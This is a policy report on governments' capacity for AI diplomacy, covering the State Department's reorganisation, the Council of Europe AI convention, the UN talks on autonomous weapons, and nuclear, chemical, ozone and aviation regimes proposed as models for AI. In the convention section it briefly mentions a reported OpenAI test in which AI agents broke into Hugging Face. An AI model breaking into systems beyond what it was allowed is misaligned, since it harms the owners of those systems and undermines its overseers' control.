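In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to cut the State Department from 734 bureaus and offices to 602. The plan would merge the bureaus descended from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) back into one, after four reshuffles since the late 1990s (Kimball 2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge of them, told the Senate in March 2026 that the merger was "long overdue" (DiNanno 2026). Current and former officials told Kimball that it would probably reduce the government's capacity, since one assistant secretary would do the work of two.

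The reorganisation also divided responsibility for digital technology. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, founded in 2022, had reported to the deputy secretary and criticised Chinese hacking. Rubio put it under the department's economic growth office (DiMolfetta, *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorganization*). A new Bureau of Emerging Threats in the arms control wing took on cyberattacks and AI. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that economic officials would probably pay less attention to security problems. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the economic and security sides of cyber work reinforce each other and should stay together.

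The Bureau of Emerging Threats has five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). Its job is to counter the misuse of technology by adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its analysts could help a delegation to Beijing, but people whose main task is to counter China may not know what China might accept. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* reports that nearly a year passed between Rubio's announcement of the bureau and any detailed explanation of its purpose. It is less clear what happened to the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology, which Seth Center headed when he went to Geneva in 2024.

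An agreement limiting AI training would need people from nearly all of these offices. The arms control bureau knows about inspections, the emerging threats bureau about misuse and the cyber bureau about digital diplomacy, while the Commerce Department has the government's main team for testing AI models. Coordinating them would be hard. ACDA was legally required to coordinate the government's arms control research, but other agencies did not routinely ask its advice, and its officials told GAO that they lacked the resources and "clout" to do the job. A State Department coordinator would face the same problem today, with even more agencies involved and the Treasury in charge of the talks.

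### China, Europe and small states

Governments' AI expertise tends to be outside the foreign ministry. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, says that the diplomatic channels that would have to negotiate AI agreements are "largely unaware of AI's implications", though this is not true of every country.

China has also moved its AI talks from the foreign ministry, which handled them in 2024, to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handled them as part of the trade talks in 2026. The foreign ministry's arms control department has represented China on military AI at the United Nations. For technical advice, Chinese officials can turn to state-backed laboratories and universities, several of which joined a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this advice reaches the negotiators.

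The United Kingdom has the clearest source of technical support. In 2023 it announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and committed £100 million over two years. The institute belongs to the science ministry rather than the Foreign Office, but British diplomats can consult government employees who have tested advanced models themselves. Chatham House finds that most regulators rely on developers to report on themselves or to grant access voluntarily. It also estimates that a major AI company spends more than £100 million in a week. That spending is a poor measure of diplomatic strength, because a government can negotiate about frontier models without training one, but it shows why the institute may struggle to match company salaries.

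The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Chatham House puts the funding for enforcing and implementing the EU's AI Act at €1 billion. The Commission can negotiate treaties on matters within the EU's powers, but the member governments must first authorise the talks. National security remains the responsibility of the 27 member governments, so a ban on certain military uses of AI would mostly be a matter for them. These governments vary greatly in how many AI specialists they employ.

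Singapore, a small but rich state, can get technical advice on AI without building a large government laboratory. Its digital ministry leads on AI policy and in 2024 designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. Few small states have such a university centre to draw on. Many developing countries have no frontier developers and depend on the United States or China for AI technology, which Chatham House says leads them to prioritise access over regulation. Their diplomats may have good reason to focus on access to chips, but that will leave them little time to study the details of a proposed safety treaty.

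### Ways to build capacity

The most ambitious option is a dedicated office. Graham asked Congress either to recreate an independent arms control agency or to restore the terms of the merger by law, with separate bureaus, a seat at the National Security Council and direct access to the president. He was thinking of nuclear weapons, but a government could do either for AI. The cost would be modest, since Congress authorised $20.9 million for ACDA in 1984, roughly $65 million in today's money. An independent agency could push for an agreement when other departments found it inconvenient, but ACDA's experience suggests that it would achieve little if the president did not want an agreement. It would also take years to establish, whereas a senior official with a small staff and the president's support could start at once.

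Rehearsing inspections may be the ACDA practice most worth copying. A government could send a mock inspection team to one of its own data centres, let the operators try to hide a training run, and record what the inspectors learned that they shouldn't have. It would not need another country's consent, and its negotiators would find out which kinds of access they could safely offer before China asked for them. The main drawbacks would be interrupted computing and the demands on scarce engineers' time. Such trials also need cooperation between departments, which ACDA lost in 1967 when Congress made the Defense Department withdraw from their joint trials, known as CLOUD GAP.

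A technology envoy is cheaper than an agency. Denmark appointed the first technology ambassador in 2017 and gave the post an office in Silicon Valley, so that companies and other governments would know whom to call. An envoy can build contacts and notice problems early, but one without authority over the defence or trade ministry cannot offer what those ministries control. The contacts may also be lost if the next minister abolishes the post.

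Foreign ministries could also borrow specialists. American agencies can take staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for two years at a time, but not from companies. Engineers from AI developers would know more about the latest models, but they might expect to return to a company that the treaty would restrict. Borrowed specialists also need information that others hold. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency relied on data from the Defense Department and other agencies, and in at least one case it waited more than two years for it. When borrowed specialists leave, they take their experience with them, so the ministry still needs permanent staff.

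The United States could get some experienced diplomats back quickly. *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on a bill that would let dismissed Foreign Service officers return without retaking the entrance test. The American Foreign Service Association also wants Congress to create ways for them to come back. They would bring contacts and negotiating experience, though most would still need training in AI.

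Some help could come from outside government. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* describes a new programme, led by Reed Schuler and Lucia Velasco, that offers neutral support to governments running diplomatic processes on AI. It holds private round tables, writes briefings, connects officials with technical experts, and tries to preserve knowledge when one official or host country hands over to the next. It also studies what a workable agreement might contain. The lab thinks AI diplomacy lacks the experienced practitioners, regular informal exchanges and institutional memory that have built up over decades in nuclear security, climate and trade.

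Small states could benefit most, because the lab could give them briefings they would struggle to produce themselves. American and Chinese officials might also find a university a comfortable place to test ideas without committing their governments. The lab has not yet published a budget or any results, so it is too early to say how much difference it makes. It cannot clear a negotiating position with the Pentagon or assess secret intelligence, and foreign ministries would still need officials with the time and AI knowledge to use its advice.

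## What have multilateral AI negotiations produced so far?

Talks among larger groups of states have produced one binding treaty on AI, an agreement to continue discussing autonomous weapons for two more years, and a UN panel whose reports are not binding. The treaty does not cover defence or most research.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its foreign ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the drafting took two years, and the drafters came from all 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries, among them the United States and the Vatican. Academics and civil society groups also contributed. China and Russia did not take part. The Council had expelled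 Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

A framework convention sets general duties and lets each country decide how to meet them. Parties to this one must ensure that AI use respects human rights and does not undermine elections or courts. They must assess the risks of AI systems and take measures that match their severity and likelihood. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to get enough information to challenge the outcome. A city that used AI to decide who receives housing benefit, for example, would have to keep records that a rejected applicant could use in an appeal. Governments must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though the convention itself does not ban any.

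These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, article 3 lets governments either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which they have chosen. This was a compromise between governments that wanted the same rules for everyone and those, including the United States, that preferred to cover only the public sector. As a result, a chatbot company could face the convention's rules in one country and perhaps little more than guidance in another.

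The exemptions matter more for advanced AI. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although it must still follow the rest of international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so most training runs would fall outside it. The convention might still cover the OpenAI test in which agents broke into Hugging Face, under the exception for harmful testing, but it has no deadline or procedure for warning another country about such an incident.

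Each party must have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they are supposed to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

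The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. It enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Unlike the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it does not require ratification by specific countries.

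The Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA reports that the European Parliament approved the EU's accession to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, leaving the final decision to the member governments in the EU Council. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the freedom to adapt the measures to each country's legal system. His government then planned to compare the convention with its own laws before ratifying, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk. The United States signed under the Biden administration, but its signature does not amount to ratification either.

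### Autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its parties include the United States, Russia and China. For more than ten years, they have discussed whether to add a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They decide by consensus, so any delegation can block a text by objecting.

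In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. The United Nations (2025) document that records this mandate also calls for legal, military and technological expertise. The group met for ten days a year. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the delegations' proposals into a single draft in 2024 and kept revising it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, lists wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus" and adds that nothing was agreed until everything was. This rule lets a delegation concede one paragraph in return for another, but it also lets any delegation reopen the whole text in the last week.

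On the final evening, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A gun that its crew normally aims would probably count if it could also find and fire at targets by itself. Delegations had also asked what "specific group of targets" meant, and In den Bosch said it meant a group that the people planning the attack had identified themselves, such as a particular formation. So if officers tell a weapon to look for tanks and it selects which ones to hit, the definition covers it. Without this clarification, a government might have argued that "every tank in the valley" was a specific group.

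Turkey's delegate spoke next and said Turkey would accept the report on the understanding that it created no new legal duties and that the word "must" only restated obligations each country already had. Turkey also thought the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. In den Bosch then suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets delegates finish after their deadline. The group adopted the report with a formal date of 4 September. The full title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) ends with "Consensus Without Agreement?", which fits Turkey's position well.

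The report says that people must exercise control and judgement to keep these weapons within the law, and it lists ways of reducing risks and holding people accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report. The final version left out references to the weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable. It also covered only the law of armed conflict, while earlier versions had covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria made a similar complaint the following week, at a meeting of governments to prepare for the Review Conference, where the parties would decide what to do next. Its delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

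At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Most parties disagreed. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, up from the 66 parties that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August. On 29 October, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* by Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for Lex International and clearly wants a treaty.

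### The 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the EU speak, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*. Once the substantive talks began, a clear majority supported a proposal by the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to it:

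- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
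- By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The parties adopted the last version. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts' 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and they can now draft a whole one, but any party can still stop it from becoming law.

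In his headline, Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, and he says both countries weakened the text during the week. But the only objections he describes from the last few hours are Russian. He also relies partly on unnamed delegates, because the talks were private.

Supporters of a treaty could instead use article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a protocol, though that conference might adopt the consensus rule too. They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, so a ban without the main military powers may also have trouble keeping its members.

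### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue for governments. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel through an open call, and the Assembly appointed 40 members in February 2026 after an independent review. They serve in a personal capacity rather than representing their governments or employers, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its members include technical researchers and specialists in policy and ethics, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*.

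The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven areas, from AI science and security to jobs and child safety. It warned that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

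The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed AI's opportunities, human oversight and the gap between rich and poor countries. The main novelty was the breadth of participation, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) that the meeting gave every country a seat at the table for the first time. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and more than 500 of them asked for the process to continue after July. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

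Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI and helped to lead one of the Geneva sessions, hopes that the panel will supply evidence and the Dialogue will turn it into direction for policymakers (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Neither body can do more than that by itself. Under the Assembly's resolution, the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, so delegates have no treaty text to adopt. Both bodies also deal only with civilian uses of AI. China prefers the UN as a forum, but to get binding rules there it would have to persuade other states to open negotiations on them.

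### Wide membership and deep obligations

| | Participants | New obligations | Speed | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 57 states and the EU, without China or Russia | Binding for parties, flexible for private companies, none on defence | Two years to draft | Governments' own experts, with academics present |
| Autonomous weapons talks | CCW parties, including the US, Russia and China | None yet | More than ten years, with at least two to come | Legal, military and technical experts, for 30 days in three years |
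| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | First report within five months of the panel's appointment | 40 independent experts who publish for everyone |

The agreements in the table seem to trade wide membership against deep obligations. The convention's drafters secured binding duties partly by letting each country decide how to carry them out, an approach Filkov liked. The UN included every state but imposed no obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both nearly universal membership and inspections, so the number of states cannot be the only obstacle to deep obligations.

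In the autonomous weapons talks, a few powerful states opposed new law, and the consensus rule let them block it. The 163 countries that voted for the October resolution could write a strict treaty among themselves, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Presidents Trump and Xi could reach their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen without anyone else's agreement, though they left it vague and unwritten.

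An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would need fewer members at the start than one on autonomous weapons, which dozens of armies could deploy. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Dialogue, points out in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two could cover most of the relevant companies. Other countries would have good reason to resent being left out, since they would share the risks and might lose access to the technology.

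### Were the delegations short of expertise?

Disagreement explains the Russian delegation's behaviour in November much better than a lack of staff does. The head of the delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. But Schialer had published his proposal on 23 October, almost a month before the vote, so the Russian government had plenty of time to send instructions if it wanted a treaty. Russia had also already opposed new restrictions in September. Other delegates suspected a tactic, because a diplomat who claims to have no authority to compromise can make everyone else do the compromising.

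The Council of Europe convention explicitly exempts defence and national security because governments wanted to keep control of both areas.

Capacity probably had more effect on the quality of the texts. Diplomats who change a mandate several times in one night have little chance to consult engineers or lawyers at home, and small delegations have the fewest people to check each version. CCW members also have very little time together. Their 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. More time might have helped them avoid the "framework protocol", but it would not have changed Russia's position.

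The UN's consultations offer some evidence that governments feel short of expertise. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At the UN, though, capacity-building usually means help with infrastructure, research and skills, and few governments were asking for treaty lawyers. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, talked about countries that still struggle with internet connections. The panel's reports may nevertheless help diplomats from countries with few AI researchers prepare for talks.

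States can also use expertise to weaken a text. Turkey's statement offered a careful legal analysis of the draft report, paragraph by paragraph, to ensure that the report added nothing to Turkey's obligations. Thirty days of expert meetings produced a definition that Turkey, Russia and the United States could all accept, but they still disagreed about whether the weapons it describes need any new law.

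## Which existing international regimes have been proposed as models for AI?

The multilateral talks on AI have created few obligations, so people who want a stronger agreement tend to look at what governments have already accepted for other technologies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four kinds of institution that AI might need, each with precedents:

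- a commission of experts who assess the evidence, like the UN's climate science panel
- an organisation that sets safety standards, helps states adopt them and perhaps monitors compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the International Civil Aviation Organization
- a partnership that gives poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as Gavi does with vaccines
- a joint safety research project, like the physics laboratory CERN

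The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of what was proposed for an expert commission. Maas and Villalobos (2023) surveyed a wider range of proposals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites that survey and lists aims such as building consensus, enforcing regulations, preparing for emergencies and sharing benefits. The regimes behind these proposals differ most in how they get reluctant states to join and in what happens to a state that cheats.

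### Nuclear technology: restraint in return for access

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Each country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find, helped by cameras and tamper-evident seals.

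A board of 35 countries runs the International Atomic Energy Agency. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 countries to two-year terms, balancing the seats across regions. Wasil and colleagues think an AI agency could likewise reserve seats for the leading AI countries while representing the rest of the world.

The IAEA cannot punish a country itself, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear work that Iran had kept secret. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, even though inspectors could show that Iran was complying. Iran kept complying for a while, according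 to the agency's reports, then gradually stopped. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of its nuclear sites.

In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would start by testing frontier models, then develop safeguards, monitor whether countries apply them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to comply, because they could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier developers. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would carry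 out random checks that chips were where their owners claimed.

Chips take the place of uranium in this plan, and in one respect they are easier to control. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He admits that the plan would be much less attractive if developers stopped needing enormous data centres, for example because they found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many small sites.

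In other respects, chips are harder to control than uranium. They are not radioactive, so inspectors have less to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports this objection and a more serious one, that once someone releases a trained model's weights, controls on the hardware that trained it come too late. Nuclear technology has no close parallel, since someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

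Another common objection is that companies own most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Private ownership makes an agreement harder to carry out but need not rule one out. In Japan, private companies run nuclear power stations and let IAEA inspectors in.

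I would be more worried about whom the treaty restrains.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily at some civilian sites. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would inspect countries such as Brazil but largely exempt the American and Chinese laboratories that train the most capable models. Belfield's agency would certify how any country that wanted to import chips regulates its frontier developers, but a threat to withhold chips would put little pressure on the United States, which designs most of them. China might join if it were offered the chips it is now denied, which would require the United States to reverse its export policy.

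The United States made an earlier offer of this kind in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body with a monopoly on it. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China do not yet share a view of AI's dangers that would give them a similar common interest, and nothing comparable to Hiroshima has happened with AI.

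McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that governments needed about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons to negotiate the nuclear treaty and bring it into force. Countries that consider building nuclear weapons outside the treaty face international shame, and he thinks an AI treaty could still have a similar moral effect. But he expects stigma to work less well for a technology that others can easily replicate, and governments would first have to agree on which of AI's many uses to stigmatize.

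Nobody has tested the nuclear comparison in a strict sense. Hatz reviewed historical studies and policy arguments, but only those that drew lessons from the nuclear case, which may have excluded some sceptics. Even so, most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stressed its limits. She concludes that the comparison is most useful in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as providing terms for strategic problems, drawing attention to past failures, and making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The Baruch Plan is more useful for the last two purposes than as a blueprint.

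### Chemical weapons: declarations and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons while letting the chemical industry operate. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry uses them. Each country declares the plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. Each country also needs a national authority to work with the OPCW and make sure domestic law enforces the ban.

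Besides these routine visits, any member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under a consensus rule like the one in the autonomous weapons talks, the accused country or a friendly government could block the inspection by objecting.

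Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections for AI like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also draws structural lessons from the convention, though it warns that every such comparison has significant limits. In an AI version, countries might declare their large data centres and training runs, with stricter rules for the most dangerous categories. A government that suspected an undeclared data centre could demand to see it. The convention fits AI better than the nuclear bargain does because it applies the same ban to every member, including the great powers, and because it was designed for a large private industry with mostly harmless customers.

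The comparison is weakest when it comes to software, which is easy to copy. Once challenge inspectors reach the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them into the disputed site, although they may watch the exits while they wait. That delay matters less with nerve agents, which can leave traces on pipes and in soil. But an operator could send a trained model over a network, or carry it past the inspectors on a few portable drives, and then erase the original. The chips left behind would look the same whatever they had been running. Challenge inspections for AI would therefore need records that the operator made during training and could not rewrite afterwards.

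Enforcement has been disappointing too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons and did not cooperate with investigators. The other members suspended its rights and privileges in April 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW found the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no inspection, although Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council. The United States and China also have Security Council vetoes, so neither the nuclear nor the chemical procedure could be used to punish the two countries that matter most for AI.

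The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, did worse. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret programme called Biopreparat that employed more than 50,000 people, and other governments learned its extent only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification. Inspectors in the country would have made a programme of that size much harder to keep secret, though they might have missed some of the work. An American ambassador made a similar point in 2001, when the United States rejected a proposed inspection system partly because cheats could still hide work at undeclared sites.

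### The ozone layer: cuts that members can speed up

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, at first dealt mainly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It required countries to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then halve it in stages by the late 1990s. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 they also had a fund to help them pay for the change.

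Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing both suppliers and customers. Every UN member state eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty or waiting for national legislatures. Members first try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit normally binds all members six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment. Members used adjustments to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out, and then to move the deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996.

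Ho and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel as a precedent for their expert commission, but the protocol's adjustment procedure may be more useful to a treaty on AI. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that saving comes from better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed, so a cap on training compute would have to be lowered from time to time. A similar adjustment clause would let members do this at a regular meeting.

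The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, shows the danger of having no such procedure. Its members update their lists by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates, so other countries have introduced their own controls outside the arrangement. Majority voting would solve that problem in a large group, but the United States might refuse to join if other countries could outvote it on limits on its own AI industry. In a treaty between only the United States and China, majority voting would not help, because both would have to agree to every change.

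AI's general usefulness is the main obstacle to copying the rest of the treaty. CFCs had a limited number of uses, and chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. Trager and colleagues write that American producers are thought to have supported the protocol partly because they wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules. A frontier developer might want that too, but it has no obvious substitute to sell for a more capable general-purpose model. Specialised systems could replace some uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but a customer who wants one assistant for coding, translation and accounts would notice the difference. A treaty that only stopped developers from going beyond today's models would be easier to accept than a phase-out, because users could keep what they already have.

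Atmospheric measurements also help scientists detect cheating on the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. They couldn't detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases no gas that they could measure from elsewhere.

### Civil aviation: international standards, national regulators

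The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards for flying. It audits how well each country supervises its own airlines and airports, then publishes the results. ICAO leaves enforcement, such as grounding aircraft, to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if their government's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the world's big markets therefore has good reason to regulate them to ICAO standards.

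Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization on the same lines, which would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's regulator would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator was doing its job. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. The organisation could eventually make enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by coordinating with each other.

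This approach is the best answer to the objection about private ownership, because it uses the regulators who already have legal power over companies. It also keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratories, so governments would have less reason to fear that inspections were a cover for stealing secrets. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would presumably welcome keeping foreign inspectors out, but governments also worry about theft. States without much expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

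A looser arrangement could do some of this without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common rules against money laundering and review each other's performance. Reviewers check whether a country's laws exist and whether they work in practice, and the task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. An AI counterpart could ask countries to require cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of computing power. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the task force also follow its standards because they think it is in their interest.

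Rapid change is a bigger problem for an AI regime modelled on aviation than for aviation itself. Regulators have had decades to learn what makes an aircraft safe, whereas Anthropic's tests for dangerous biological knowledge gave ambiguous results even for its own models. International standard-setting is also slow, and Ho and colleagues observe that an AI model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next. They suggest that the organisation work with faster expert bodies, or that a smaller group of countries deal with urgent risks first. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later, but no such organisation exists yet.

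Imports would also be harder to police. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can find it. But if a German furniture company used an uncertified model to design a chair, a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at the chair. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to change. Losing foreign customers would also be a weaker threat to the United States or China, whose developers have large markets at home, than to a small country that depends on international flights.

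The proposal leaves out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues think arms control would take too long and that experience with civilian rules could be useful later. The aviation convention also exempts military aircraft, but AI is harder to separate into military and civilian kinds because an army and a bank can use the same model. A government could avoid the rules by moving a prohibited training run into its defence ministry. The aviation model is therefore better suited to raising commercial developers' safety standards than to limiting a race between governments.

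*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* highlights another part of aviation and shipping governance, incident investigation, which might be worth copying even without certification. When investigators publish the causes of a crash, they help airlines in every country avoid similar ones. A similar practice for AI could help other developers learn from warnings sent through the US-China incident channel.

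### CERN: shared research

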